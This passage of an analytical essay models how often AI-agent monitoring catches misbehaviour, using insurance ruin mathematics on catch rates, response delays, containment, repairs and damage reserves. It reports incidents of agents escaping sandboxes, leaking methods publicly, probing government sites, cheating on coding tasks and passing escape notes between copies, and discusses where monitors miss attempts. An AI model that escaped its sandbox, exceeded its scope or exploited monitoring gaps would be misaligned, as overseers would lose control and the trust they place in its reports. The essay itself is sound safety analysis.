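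Hall and Thompson reach a similar view from their own results. They consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

Leading AI companies review far fewer cases than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review. At those rates, the fictional company would escalate 100 to 1,000 cases a year.

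To escalate no more than 1,000 cases and still include 95 real attempts, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, about 550 times lower than 5%. Hall and Thompson's recall figures don't apply at that rate. Recall would presumably be lower, and their figure for sandbagging was already only about 80%.

If reviewers drew Anthropic's 50 transcripts at random from the 100,000, each transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. In practice, AI agents often screen the transcripts first, so a serious case should have much better odds. But this first pass can also discard a real attempt, and a flagged attempt isn't caught if a later filter discards the flag. The formula should therefore use the recall of the whole chain, up to the point where a person or system can respond.

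The chain in OpenAI's October account has four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, then a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged and the layers make independent errors, three layers, each with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would reduce the 500,000 false alarms to about 1,250 and overall recall to 86%. Layers built on similar models probably share some errors, so more false alarms would survive and recall would fall less.

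Thorough review by AI also costs money. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model usage to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and the 1.2 million file fragments the agents had left behind. That is around $300 per transcript. Even so, METR warned that its analysis agents may have made errors it hadn't caught.

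### Delay

Whether a response is in time depends on the harm as much as on the monitor. A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that the time between an attempt and its damage is exponentially distributed with mean w, and that a response always takes time D. The share of responses that arrive in time is then

timeliness = e^(−D/w)

To reach 90%, the company has to respond within about a tenth of the average time to damage.

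In March, OpenAI said that its more severe cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report about an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was killed.

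If attempts take a day on average to do damage, a total delay of 2.8 hours gives a timeliness of 89%. If they take an hour on average, timeliness falls to 6%, but stopping the run as soon as a person looked at it, after 18 minutes, would raise it to 74%. A faster monitor would have made little difference in this incident, because nearly all of the delay came after the review began. This is one case, and the reviewer may have had good reasons to let the run continue.

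Some actions do their damage at once, and a monitor that reads a run after it ends can't prevent any of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one such case, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. A monitor could not have prevented the submission by reading the transcript afterward, whether an hour or months later, though an early warning may make it easier to withdraw a form.

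For harm of this kind, the monitor has to act before the action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this during the company's evaluations. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape their test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

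A blocking monitor may be worth having even if its recall is lower. Suppose half of all attempts do their damage immediately. A monitor that reads finished runs with 98% recall can catch at most 49% of attempts in time to prevent damage. One that blocks actions with 85% recall could catch up to 85%, if the agent doesn't get around its blocks. However, the blocking monitor has less information, since it has to judge an action without knowing what the agent will do next.

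False alarms do more harm when they interrupt work. The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, which it says did not weaken the safeguards. Unless the monitor itself improves, interrupting less often wastes less time but makes it more likely that a real attempt gets through.

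### Containment

Even a quick response can fail to contain the damage. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox and posted its results in a pull request on GitHub. The company quickly closed the pull request, but several participants in the same public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six successive record submissions cited it, including one by a rival company's model. The results did no obvious harm, but closing the page would have contained very little if the agent had posted customers' passwords.

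How well a response contains damage depends heavily on what the agent can reach. If the agent only runs commands on a server the company controls, stopping the process is usually enough. Once it has sent a payment or copied data elsewhere, the company depends on other people to reverse the effect.

Tests of monitoring often leave this factor out. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that independent evaluators could test from inside an AI company, such as that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. It explicitly excludes sandboxes and blocking. That is a reasonable division of work, but a company that passed all of these tests would still not know its catch rate.

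A sandbox can also stop an attempt that no monitor has flagged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats sandboxing and blocking safeguards as layers of defence alongside monitoring. In the ruin model, if a restriction makes an action harmless from the start, the action no longer counts as an attempt, so a falls. If the restriction only limits the loss, it is a damage cap. Either way, the company shouldn't count the same protection again in c.

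No company has published figures for all four factors in one deployment, but some published figures give a rough idea of coverage and recall. Coverage of 75% with recall of 71% would mean that monitors flag about 53% of attempts, and coverage of 99.9% with recall of 98% would mean that they flag about 98%. Srivastava requires all the estimates to describe the same failures, but these figures come from different systems and different kinds of misbehaviour. The public evidence on timeliness and containment consists mostly of single incidents, so the 90% and 95% in the worked example remain guesses.

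## What happens after a catch: carrying on, repairing or stopping

So far, we have assumed that a catch prevents one loss and that the fictional company's agents then go on to the next episode with the same a, c and q. The company could instead repair whatever went wrong, or shut the agents down for good. Its long-run risk depends heavily on which of these three responses it chooses.

If a catch ends only the episode, the chance of a catastrophic miss rises towards 100% over time, as before. If there are 100 attempts a year, 90% are caught and 1% of the misses are catastrophic, the company should expect 0.1 catastrophic misses a year. The chance of at least one is then 9.5% over one year and 99.995% over a hundred years.

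### Stopping at the first catch

Now suppose the first catch ends the whole deployment. Each attempt then has three possible results. Monitoring catches it with probability c. The attempt causes a catastrophe with probability (1 − c)q. Otherwise, with probability (1 − c)(1 − q), it is an ordinary miss and the agents carry on.

Catch and catastrophe are therefore in a race. The chance that k ordinary misses come first and a catastrophe follows is [(1 − c)(1 − q)]^k × (1 − c)q. Adding this up over every k gives a geometric series, whose sum is

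lifetime risk = (1 − c)q / ((1 − c)q + c)

With c at 90% and q at 1%, this is 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.11%. The result is the same whether the company plans to run a million episodes or a trillion.

The attempt rate doesn't affect the risk, because episodes without an attempt don't change the odds of the race. It only affects how long the race lasts. The race takes about four days on average at 100 attempts a year and about 13 months at one attempt a year, but the risk is 0.11% either way. This assumes that agents don't time their attempts for when monitoring is weak. A company that halves its attempt rate gets twice as much work done before it has to stop, for the same lifetime risk.

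A deployment that lasts four days isn't much use, and false alarms would make it even shorter. If every alarm ended the deployment and the monitor had a 5% false-positive rate, the agents would complete about 20 episodes. Stopping for good is realistic only if the company reserves it for catches that are rare and well confirmed.

A log review that finds an ordinary miss the next day comes too late to raise the catch rate, c, but it can still lead the company to stop the agents before the next attempt. If the company noticed every miss at once and stopped, its lifetime risk would fall only from 0.11% to 0.10% with a 90% catch rate, but from 8.3% to 0.9% with a 10% catch rate.

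### Repairing one failure mode at a time

Shutting everything down is wasteful if the problem has a specific cause. One agent might delete databases because it misreads file paths, while another disables checks that get in its way, and repairing one fault may not fix the other. Each such fault is called a failure mode. If the first catch of each mode leads to a repair that removes it, a mode can cause a catastrophe only before it is first caught.

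With 20 modes, each with a 0.11% risk, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^20, or about 2.2%. That is about 20 times the risk of stopping at the first catch, but the company can keep using its agents. The result depends heavily on the number of modes, which nobody knows in advance. With 1,000 modes, the chance of catastrophe would be 67%.

It also requires monitoring to catch every mode at a reasonable rate. Suppose the monitor catches 19 of the 20 modes about 95% of the time and never catches the last. If the modes are equally common, the average catch rate is still 90%, but no catch ever leads the company to repair the last mode. That mode makes five attempts a year, 1% of them catastrophic, so it has a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and will eventually cause one. If the company had a 50% chance of noticing each ordinary miss afterwards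 and repairing the mode, that mode's lifetime risk would fall to about 2%.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, used the same reasoning for aircraft software. If each failure leads to a successful fix with probability p_fix, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. If each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, the expected number of accidents is at most

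number of faults × p_acc / p_fix

however often the faults are triggered. In the ruin model's terms, p_acc is (1 − c)q, and p_fix is the chance that an attempt leads to a lasting repair. Bishop's fixes follow failures that have already happened, so p_fix includes misses that somebody notices as well as catches.

In Bishop's hypothetical example, a fleet of aircraft has one dangerous fault. Only 1 failure in 10 leads to a fix, because engineers have to reconstruct the problem from flight recordings, and 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are therefore 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. Bishop acknowledges the main objection that the argument relies on a low average risk over the fleet's life. Early users may face a much higher risk than later ones, and a regulator would have to accept that.

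The risk falls over time because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield) gives an upper limit on the remaining failure rate. A fault with failure rate λ survives undetected for time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate at that time. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). Rarer faults contribute less because they seldom cause failures, and more frequent faults contribute less because they have probably been fixed already. If the system starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after time t is therefore at most N/(et).

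If the fictional company noticed and repaired each of its 20 failure modes the first time it caused an attempt, it should expect no more than 7.4 attempts a year after one year of use and 0.74 after ten, compared with 100 at the start. Bishop and Bloomfield checked their bound against test data from three programs with 31 faults between them, and most of the observed times to failure were at least as long as predicted. But the bound assumes stable use. A new kind of work can expose faults that the old work never triggered, and a new AI model may bring new failure modes, for which time in use counts from zero.

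### Failed and delayed repairs

Retraining a language model is a less certain repair than correcting a line of code. Let f be the chance that a catch leads to a repair that works. A mode's race now ends safely only with probability cf per attempt, so its lifetime risk is

(1 − c)q / ((1 − c)q + cf)

If f is 10%, as in Bishop's example, the risk per mode rises from 0.11% to 1.1%, and the risk from 20 modes rises to about 20%. When catastrophes are rare, doubling the chance of a successful repair halves the risk. Doubling c from 45% to 90% would cut the risk by more than half, because the monitor would also miss fewer attempts, but a company that already catches 90% of attempts can't double its catch rate.

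The table compares four responses for 20 equally common modes, assuming that repairs are immediate.

| Response to a catch | Risk over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Attempt a repair that works 10% of the time | 7.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Remove the failure mode for good | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| End the deployment | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

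Over one year, an unreliable repair is hardly better than carrying on, because most of the failure modes are still there. Over a century, the repair keeps the risk of ruin moderate, whereas carrying on makes ruin nearly certain.

If the agents keep working during a repair, the risk again depends on the attempt rate. In this example each mode produces five attempts a year, so a one-month delay before a successful repair adds about 0.04 percentage points to the mode's 0.11% risk. The total for 20 modes rises from 2.2% to about 3%. A mode with 100 attempts a year would add 0.8 points in the same month, which is a good reason to suspend the affected kind of work when a mode is frequent. In Bishop's example, letting the fleet fly during three-month repairs roughly doubles the expected number of accidents, from 0.01 to 0.021.

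### Restarting with the same model

A company that stops its agents will usually want to restart them. If it replaces the stopped agent with another copy of the same model and repairs nothing, the race begins again with the same odds. Each race is then one cycle of a renewal process, in which everything after a restart is independent of what came before.

The fictional company's cycles would last about four days, with a 0.11% risk of catastrophe in each. That makes about 90 cycles and an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year, the same as if the company had carried on, so stopping without a repair only adds downtime. If every restart took 30 days, the risk per episode would be unchanged, and the yearly risk would fall to 1.2% only because the agents would be working 12% of the time.

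When a rare event needs many cycles, the time until it happens is close to exponentially distributed, with

rate = risk per cycle / mean cycle length

To see why, suppose each cycle carries risk p and lasts μ on average. About t/μ cycles have passed by time t, so the chance of survival is about e^(−pt/μ), by the same approximation as for episodes. Some cycles may be much longer or shorter than average, but these differences largely cancel out over hundreds of cycles. The same argument applies to a backlog of damage that keeps returning to zero.

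*Metastability of hard-core dynamics on bipartite graphs* (2017) studies particle systems that stay in one state for a long time before switching to another. It proves a version of this result when the risk per cycle is small and the cycle in which the event happens is short compared with the total wait. *Estimates of the probability of a regenerative process reaching a high level* (Akbash, Matsak and Zakusylo, 2025) bounds the error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the risk per cycle as long as extremely long cycles are rare enough. At a risk of 0.11% per cycle, the exponential formula should be more than accurate enough, given how uncertain c and q are.

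It is more doubtful that a restart is a fresh start. Foxall and Soubrier (2025), in *Time of appearance of a large gap*, say the essential condition is that the system forgets its past in less time than the rare event takes to arrive. Agents can break this condition by leaving things behind. Bouke found seven incidents in which several agents shared information through channels nobody had intended for that, including a dormant public wiki and a package registry. A new copy that finds its predecessor's notes on how to get out of a sandbox does not have the same odds of getting out as the first copy had.

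Developers also change their models and safeguards between cycles. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had halted training for the second time in three months. OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again. In one incident under review, agents had found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The incidents dated from the summer and the pause came in late September, so OpenAI was responding to misses that people noticed late. The pause affected training rather than a deployment, and two pauses are too few to estimate a cycle length, but the pattern is to stop, repair and restart.

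If the cycles differ, the waiting time is still roughly exponential, but its rate changes over time. *Crossover times in bipartite networks with activity constraints and time-varying switching rates* (2019) derives this for repeated trials whose risk and length depend on when they start. The direction of change then matters more than the starting risk. If every repair halved the risk of the next cycle, the fictional company's total risk over all future cycles would be about 0.22%. If each cycle were 10% riskier than the last, perhaps because new models were more capable, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 cycles would be over 70%, compared with about 5% at constant risk.

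### Competing outcomes within one episode

Within an episode, an agent that can't complete its task may keep trying until it does something harmful. Bouke's competing-hazards model describes this race between completing the task and causing harm. Bouke calls each try at the task an "attempt", whether or not it is harmful, but we use "try" below to avoid confusion.

An episode has a budget of K tries. On each try, the agent completes the task within its permitted scope with probability s, stops safely with probability g, or escapes its scope with probability e. A monitor may also end the run, with probability d. If none of these happens, the agent tries again. When the probabilities stay constant and h is their sum, the chance of an escape within the budget is

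F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With an unlimited budget, this becomes e/h, escape's share of all the ways the episode can end. The lifetime risk of a deployment that stops at the first catch has the same form, with catastrophe replacing escape and a catch as the only other ending.

When the number of tries is limited, the risk of escape also depends on how quickly runs tend to end. Bouke gives an example with ten tries in which the agent is as likely to escape as to complete the task, and nothing else can end the run early. If both probabilities are 1% per try, the chance of an escape is 9.15%. If both are 10%, it is 44.6%. With unlimited tries, the risk would be 50% in both cases, but the slower agent usually runs out of tries before either happens. A cap on retries therefore reduces the risk. To keep it below 5%, the slower agent could have at most five tries, while the faster one would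 exceed the limit on its first. The calculation assumes that an agent behaves the same however many tries it has, which may not be true if it knows how many remain.

Bouke's e is the product of a, the probability of an out-of-scope action, and b, the probability that the action takes effect, so halving either one halves e. He warns that a and b don't cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers. The table matches his terms to those of the ruin model.

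| Bouke's model | Ruin model |
|---|---|
| a, chance of an out-of-scope action per try | Contributes to a, which is per episode |
| b, chance that the action takes effect | 1 − c if monitoring may block the action; part of a if a fixed restriction makes it harmless |
| d, chance that a monitor ends the run | Part of c if the run ends after an attempt but before damage |
| s and g, completing the task or stopping safely | No separate symbol; both lower a by ending the episode |
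| F(K), chance of an escape in one episode | Roughly a(1 − c), the chance of a miss |
| No counterpart | q, X, u and r |

For N independent agents, Bouke calculates the chance of at least one escape as 1 − (1 − F(K))^N. Replacing F(K) with qF(K) gives the chance of at least one catastrophe.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models an episode that can end only in a violation. The agent's risk level rises from safe through mild, elevated and critical to violated, depending on what data it has seen, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. An agent that reads confidential records and then emails someone outside the company has committed a violation, even if each step looked reasonable. The model has no state for finishing the task and never returns the agent to a lower level, so a violation is eventually certain from every starting point.

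That certainty follows from the design. A critical episode has about a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so a violation takes 14 steps on average, whereas the recorded episodes lasted 8.3 steps on average. Agents avoid violations mostly because the task ends first, which Bouke's s and g represent and this chain omits. The paper recommends looking at a limited number of steps, and doing so showed large differences across 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% from any level. The 85% figure may be too high, because the classifier could see that an agent had sent an email but not whether it had removed the sensitive parts.

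Probabilities per step can be estimated if the logs are detailed enough. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses regression to estimate the chance, at each step, that an agent that has held out so far will claim a reward too early. It treats runs that reach step 20 without a claim as unfinished. The regression again covers a single outcome, but Bouke proposes to use the standard extension to several competing outcomes.

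Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, add detection, containment and recovery as stages between compromise and catastrophe, each with its own speed. They measure how well a set of controls works by dividing the chance of catastrophe without them by the chance with them. For a simulated warehouse robot, the ratio is about 1.5 over 0.75 seconds, though the inputs aren't calibrated to real failures. The ratio depends on the time horizon. For the fictional company, stopping the deployment at the first catch instead of carrying on divides the risk by about 86 over one year and about 570 over ten.

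### Bouke's audit of incidents and evaluations

Bouke used his model to examine 22 incidents and 102 agent-safety evaluations. In 20 of the incidents, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope, and 19 of the 22 involved a supposedly isolated environment with an open route to the internet. Thirteen reports describe agents that carried on rather than stopping or escalating to a person, but only one of the 22 specifies whether the agent had a way to stop. In six incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its scope. This sets s to zero and makes an escape eventually certain unless the agent stops or a monitor ends the run.

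Impossible tasks seem to matter a great deal. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents built an improvised message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, assuming that both figures refer to the same set of tasks.

Giving agents a way to stop may help. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory coding tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The option may have made GPT-5 more likely to stop, less inclined to cheat, or both. A way to stop also has to work. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

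Some of these counts depend on judgement. A second reader classified the incidents independently and agreed with the first in only 55% of cases about whether the task was possible. In most of the disagreements, one reader had recorded "unknown" where the other had inferred an answer.

Of the evaluations, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. In 79, an agent that ran out of tries was counted as a failure, so their published results don't show how many agents were still trying when the budget ended.

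Only 23 evaluations distinguished, even partly, between out-of-scope actions that the environment blocked and those that took effect. The gap between attempts and successes can be large. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt and only 3 included a success. A company that recorded only the successes in the second study would measure a rate of 12% and might conclude that the agent was fairly well behaved, when its permissions had stopped it in most runs. If the company then gave the agent broader permissions, the rate could rise to as much as 92% without any change in the agent.

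## Accumulating damage, reserves and recovery

The calculations so far cover ruin from a single large miss. The Cramér–Lundberg model also covers ruin from accumulation, when ordinary misses use up the reserve faster than the company can repair the damage.

### The load condition

The model tracks how much of the reserve is still available. At time t, this balance is

B(t) = u + rt − S(t)

where u is the reserve, r is the recovery rate and S(t) is the total damage from all misses up to time t. Misses arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ(1 − c), and the damage from each is an independent draw from one distribution with mean m. The ruin probability, ψ(u), is the chance that the balance ever drops below zero.

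If the load, ρ = λ(1 − c)m / r, is above 1, the balance falls without limit in the long run, so a larger reserve only delays ruin.

Ruin is also certain when ρ is exactly 1. Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023) prove this in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition* by reducing every large loss by a tiny amount, so that ρ falls just below 1. A company with no reserve then survives with probability 1 − ρ, which is almost zero, and for any fixed reserve the chance of survival also shrinks to zero as the reduction does. The real company's losses are at least as large, so its chance of survival is no higher. The only exception is a company whose losses involve no chance at all. If it loses exactly $100,000 at the end of every month and repairs exactly $100,000 a month, its balance never falls below the starting level.

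The load condition sets a minimum catch rate of 1 − r/(λm). A company that faces 10 attempts a month and can repair one average loss a month has to catch more than 90% of attempts, however large its reserve.

### Lundberg's bound

A load below 1 makes survival possible, but the probability of survival also depends on the reserve and on how much the damage varies. The adjustment coefficient, R, summarises the effect of everything except the reserve. It is the positive solution of

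λ(1 − c)(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = rR

where E[e^(RX)] is the average of e^(RX) over the possible damage X from one miss. Lundberg's bound is then

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, proves this by following the quantity e^(−RB(t)), which is close to zero when the balance is healthy and rises above 1 when the balance is negative. In outline:

1. Over a short time h, recovery multiplies this quantity by about 1 − rRh. The possibility of a miss multiplies its average by about 1 + λ(1 − c)h(E[e^(RX)] − 1). The definition of R makes the two effects cancel, so the expected value stays at its starting level, e^(−Ru).
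2. The expected value is still e^(−Ru) if the process stops at ruin or at time t, whichever comes first.
3. If ruin has happened by then, the quantity is above 1. If not, it is still positive. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of ruin by time t.
4. That probability is therefore at most e^(−Ru) for every t, and so for all time.

Each extra unit of reserve multiplies the bound by e^(−R), so a larger R means a safer company. R exists only if very large losses are rare enough for the average in its definition to be finite, so it does not exist for some heavy-tailed damage.

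The bound becomes an exact formula when damage is exponentially distributed, meaning that small losses are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. In that case the equation gives R = (1 − ρ)/m, a formula that also appears in *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015). The exponential distribution has no memory, so the miss that causes ruin overshoots the remaining reserve by m on average, however much was left. This makes the average of e^(−RB) at ruin exactly 1/ρ. Using this value in the third step, in place of "above 1", gives

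ψ(u) = ρ e^(−(1 − ρ)u/m)

The formula depends only on the load and on how many average losses the reserve can hold.

### A worked example

Suppose a company faces λ = 10 attempts a month and catches 95% of them. The average miss costs 1 unit, which could be $100,000. The company repairs 1 unit of damage a month and has a reserve of 10 units. It expects a miss every two months, and its load and R are both 0.5. If the damage per miss is exponentially distributed, the ruin probability is 0.5 × e^(−5), or 0.34%. Lundberg's bound is twice as high, at 0.67%.

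These numbers are the baseline for later comparisons. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Load | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.34% |
| Catch rate of 94% | 0.6 | 1.1% |
| Catch rate of 90% | 1 | 100% |
| Catch rate of 97.5% | 0.25 | 0.014% |
| Recovery rate of 2 | 0.25 | 0.014% |
| Reserve of 20 | 0.5 | 0.0023% |

Lowering the catch rate from 95% to 94% makes misses a fifth more common. This triples the risk of ruin here, because ruin usually requires several misses close together. The risk from single large failures would rise by only a fifth. Halving the number of misses cuts the risk of ruin here about 24-fold for the same reason.

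The spread of the damage matters as well as its average. Yuyu Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, gives an upper limit on R:

R < 2(r − λ(1 − c)m) / (λ(1 − c)E[X²])

When damage varies more around its mean, E[X²] is larger and R has to be smaller. If every miss in the example did exactly 1 unit of damage, R would rise from 0.5 to about 1.26, and Lundberg's bound would fall to less than 1 in 280,000.

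A company shouldn't assume exponential damage just because it makes the formula simple. The fictional company in the earlier examples had a reserve worth 100 average losses, for which the formula gives a ruin probability of about 10^−22. But 1 in 1,000 of that company's misses caused damage greater than the reserve, while under exponential damage the share would be e^(−100). Almost all of the company's risk comes from single large failures, whose probability the exponential formula greatly underestimates.

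When no formula fits, a company can simulate the process, but doing this directly is slow. Many simulated histories never reach ruin, so they never end. Estimating a probability of 0.34% to within about a tenth of its value would also take roughly 30,000 histories. Lemvig describes a standard remedy of simulating a more dangerous process and weighting the results to correct for the change.

In the baseline, the more dangerous process has twice as many misses, each doing twice as much damage on average. Histories that end in ruin typically show the same pattern and reach it after a year on average. A company that tracks its unrepaired damage would therefore often have months of warning.

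### Turning the ruin probability into a yearly risk

The 0.34% risk covers all future time, not a single year, and applies to an insurer whose balance can grow without limit. Lemvig lists this unlimited growth among the criticisms of the model, since shareholders would want some of the surplus as dividends. A company running agents can't build up a balance above u, so its eventual ruin is certain. *Ruin and dividend measures in the renewal dual risk model* (2021) finds that ruin is also certain in a related model with a fixed ceiling on the surplus.

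For such a company, the 0.34% is a long-run share of time, as explained earlier, and it has to be converted into a waiting time. When damage is exponential and ruin is rare, the average time until ruin is roughly

m / (r(1 − ρ)²ψ(u))

In the baseline, the exact mean time to ruin is 1,161 months, or about 97 years. Because the backlog keeps returning to zero, the time to ruin is close to exponentially distributed, and the yearly risk settles at about 1%. Single misses larger than the reserve account for only about 0.03 percentage points of that yearly risk. A company that starts with no backlog has about a 9% chance of ruin over ten years, far more than the 0.34% that might have seemed reassuring.

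The company can use the months of warning to lower this risk. Suppose it pauses its agents whenever unrepaired damage exceeds 5 units, and restarts them once it has repaired everything. Ruin then requires the loss that takes the backlog past 5 to overshoot by another 5, which has a probability of e^(−5), or 0.67%. The yearly risk falls from about 1% to 0.09%, and the agents are idle about 7% of the time. This works only if the company discovers the damage promptly, because undiscovered damage uses up the reserve without triggering the pause.

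### Irregular gaps between misses

A Poisson process has exponentially distributed gaps between misses. In 1957, the mathematician E. Sparre Andersen proposed a more general model, in which the gaps can have any distribution as long as they are independent of one another and of the damage. If T is the gap between two misses, the adjustment coefficient becomes the positive solution of

E[e^(−rRT)] × E[e^(RX)] = 1

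The load is now m divided by the product of r and the average gap, and it must still be below 1. Lundberg's bound still holds, with almost the same proof. The balance can drop below zero only at a miss, so checking it at each miss is enough. If damage is exponential, the exact ruin probability, starting just after a miss, is (1 − Rm)e^(−Ru).

Every row of the table uses the baseline's load, damage and reserve, and an average gap of two months between misses. Only the pattern of misses varies. In the "bursty" rows, four in five gaps are short and the rest are 16 times as long on average.

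| Pattern | R | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly two months apart | 0.80 | 0.007% |
| Evenly spaced attempts, 5% missed at random | 0.51 | 0.29% |
| Exponential gaps (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.34% |
| Bursty attempts, 5% missed at random | 0.45 | 0.60% |
| Bursty misses | 0.19 | 12% |

Bursts of misses are dangerous because the company has little time to repair one loss before the next. Two companies with the same yearly damage and reserve can therefore have very different risks of ruin, in this case 0.007% and 12%.

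Bursts of attempts matter much less than bursts of misses. If monitoring misses 1 attempt in 20 at random, each gap between misses spans about 20 gaps between attempts, so most of the unevenness in those shorter gaps averages out. A company should therefore worry more about anything that makes misses cluster, such as a monitor that stops working for a week. Sparre Andersen's model captures only part of this clustering, because it treats each gap between misses as independent of the last.

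Borovkov and Dickson's *On the ruin time distribution for a Sparre Andersen process* (2007) finds that irregular gaps have the same effect over limited periods. Of three gap distributions with the same average, the most variable gave the highest probability of ruin. The paper also compares starting points, using gaps more regular than exponential ones. With a load of 91% and a reserve of 10 average losses, the probability of ruin within 100 average gaps was 18.4% when the period started just after a miss and 19.3% when it started at a random moment. The difference was small because a company with that reserve usually survives the first few misses.

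### A fixed period without recovery

Sometimes repair is possible but too slow to help within the period that matters. With r set to zero, ruin depends only on the total damage. If every miss costs the same amount m, and the reserve can absorb n misses, the probability of ruin by time t is the chance of more than n misses:

1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to n

where μ is the expected number of misses, λ(1 − c)t. For a fixed number of episodes, μ is N a (1 − c). If the reserve can't absorb even one miss, n is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−μ), the chance of at least one miss.

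In the example, the company expects six misses in a year and can absorb ten, so it has a 4.3% chance of ruin, which takes at least 11 misses. Over two years, it expects 12 misses and the chance rises to 65%. Raising the catch rate to 97.5% would lower the expected misses to three a year and the one-year chance of ruin to about 0.03%. If the damage per miss were exponentially distributed rather than fixed, the one-year chance at the original catch rate would be 12.8%, because a few large losses could exhaust the reserve.

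### Does harm from AI agents have an equivalent of capital?

All of this assumes that a reserve can absorb the harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that it can't. They work at the US Federal Reserve, though the views are their own, and they compare the risks of AI agents with those that banks cover with capital. They give three properties that capital requires and that harm from agents lacks:

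- **A common unit.** One session might leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate that would turn these into a single sum.
- **Interchangeable protection.** A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Controls on agents are less flexible, because a company can't use spare reviewers as a way to roll back a database. Their benefit also shrinks. In one simulation, an extra unit of review capacity reduced extreme financial losses by $4,056 at first, but by only $589 once review was nearly saturated.
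- **Reversibility.** A later inflow of money can make good a financial loss. No reserve can recall a stolen dataset or undo the destruction of critical equipment.

They consider the third property the most fundamental and support it with a theorem. In their example, irreversible failures cost at least $50,000 and happen in up to 0.59% of episodes. The average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is therefore at least about $29,700, however much the company spends on detection and rollback. The company tolerates only $2,500. They estimate by simulation that the true minimum is about $148,000. They conclude that the company has to prevent these failures by design, for example by never giving the agent permission to take the actions that cause them.

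The theorem assumes that review can never stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that whether this holds depends on the system, and that the result weakens in proportion to the share of such actions that review blocks. On that basis, blocking just over 98% would bring their simulated minimum below $2,500, ignoring other losses. That would be hard, but a monitor that checks commands before they run could in principle do it. Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the numbers are illustrative.

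#### Separate reserves for separate harms

A company can partly answer the first objection by keeping a separate reserve for each kind of harm, such as hours of downtime and dollars of mistaken refunds. The company counts as ruined if any reserve runs out. The probability of ruin is at most the sum of the probabilities that each reserve runs out, and nobody has to decide how many dollars an hour of downtime is worth.

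The second objection describes a real drawback of this approach. Suppose the baseline company's misses fall equally into two kinds, and that half of its reserve and half of its repair capacity are usable only for each kind. The load is still 0.5 for each kind, but each ruin probability is now 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or 4.1%. The chance that at least one reserve runs out is about 8%, compared with 0.34% when both kinds can draw on all the reserve and repair capacity. A company that counts unlike resources as a single reserve could therefore underestimate its risk more than twentyfold.

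#### Paying for harm and undoing it

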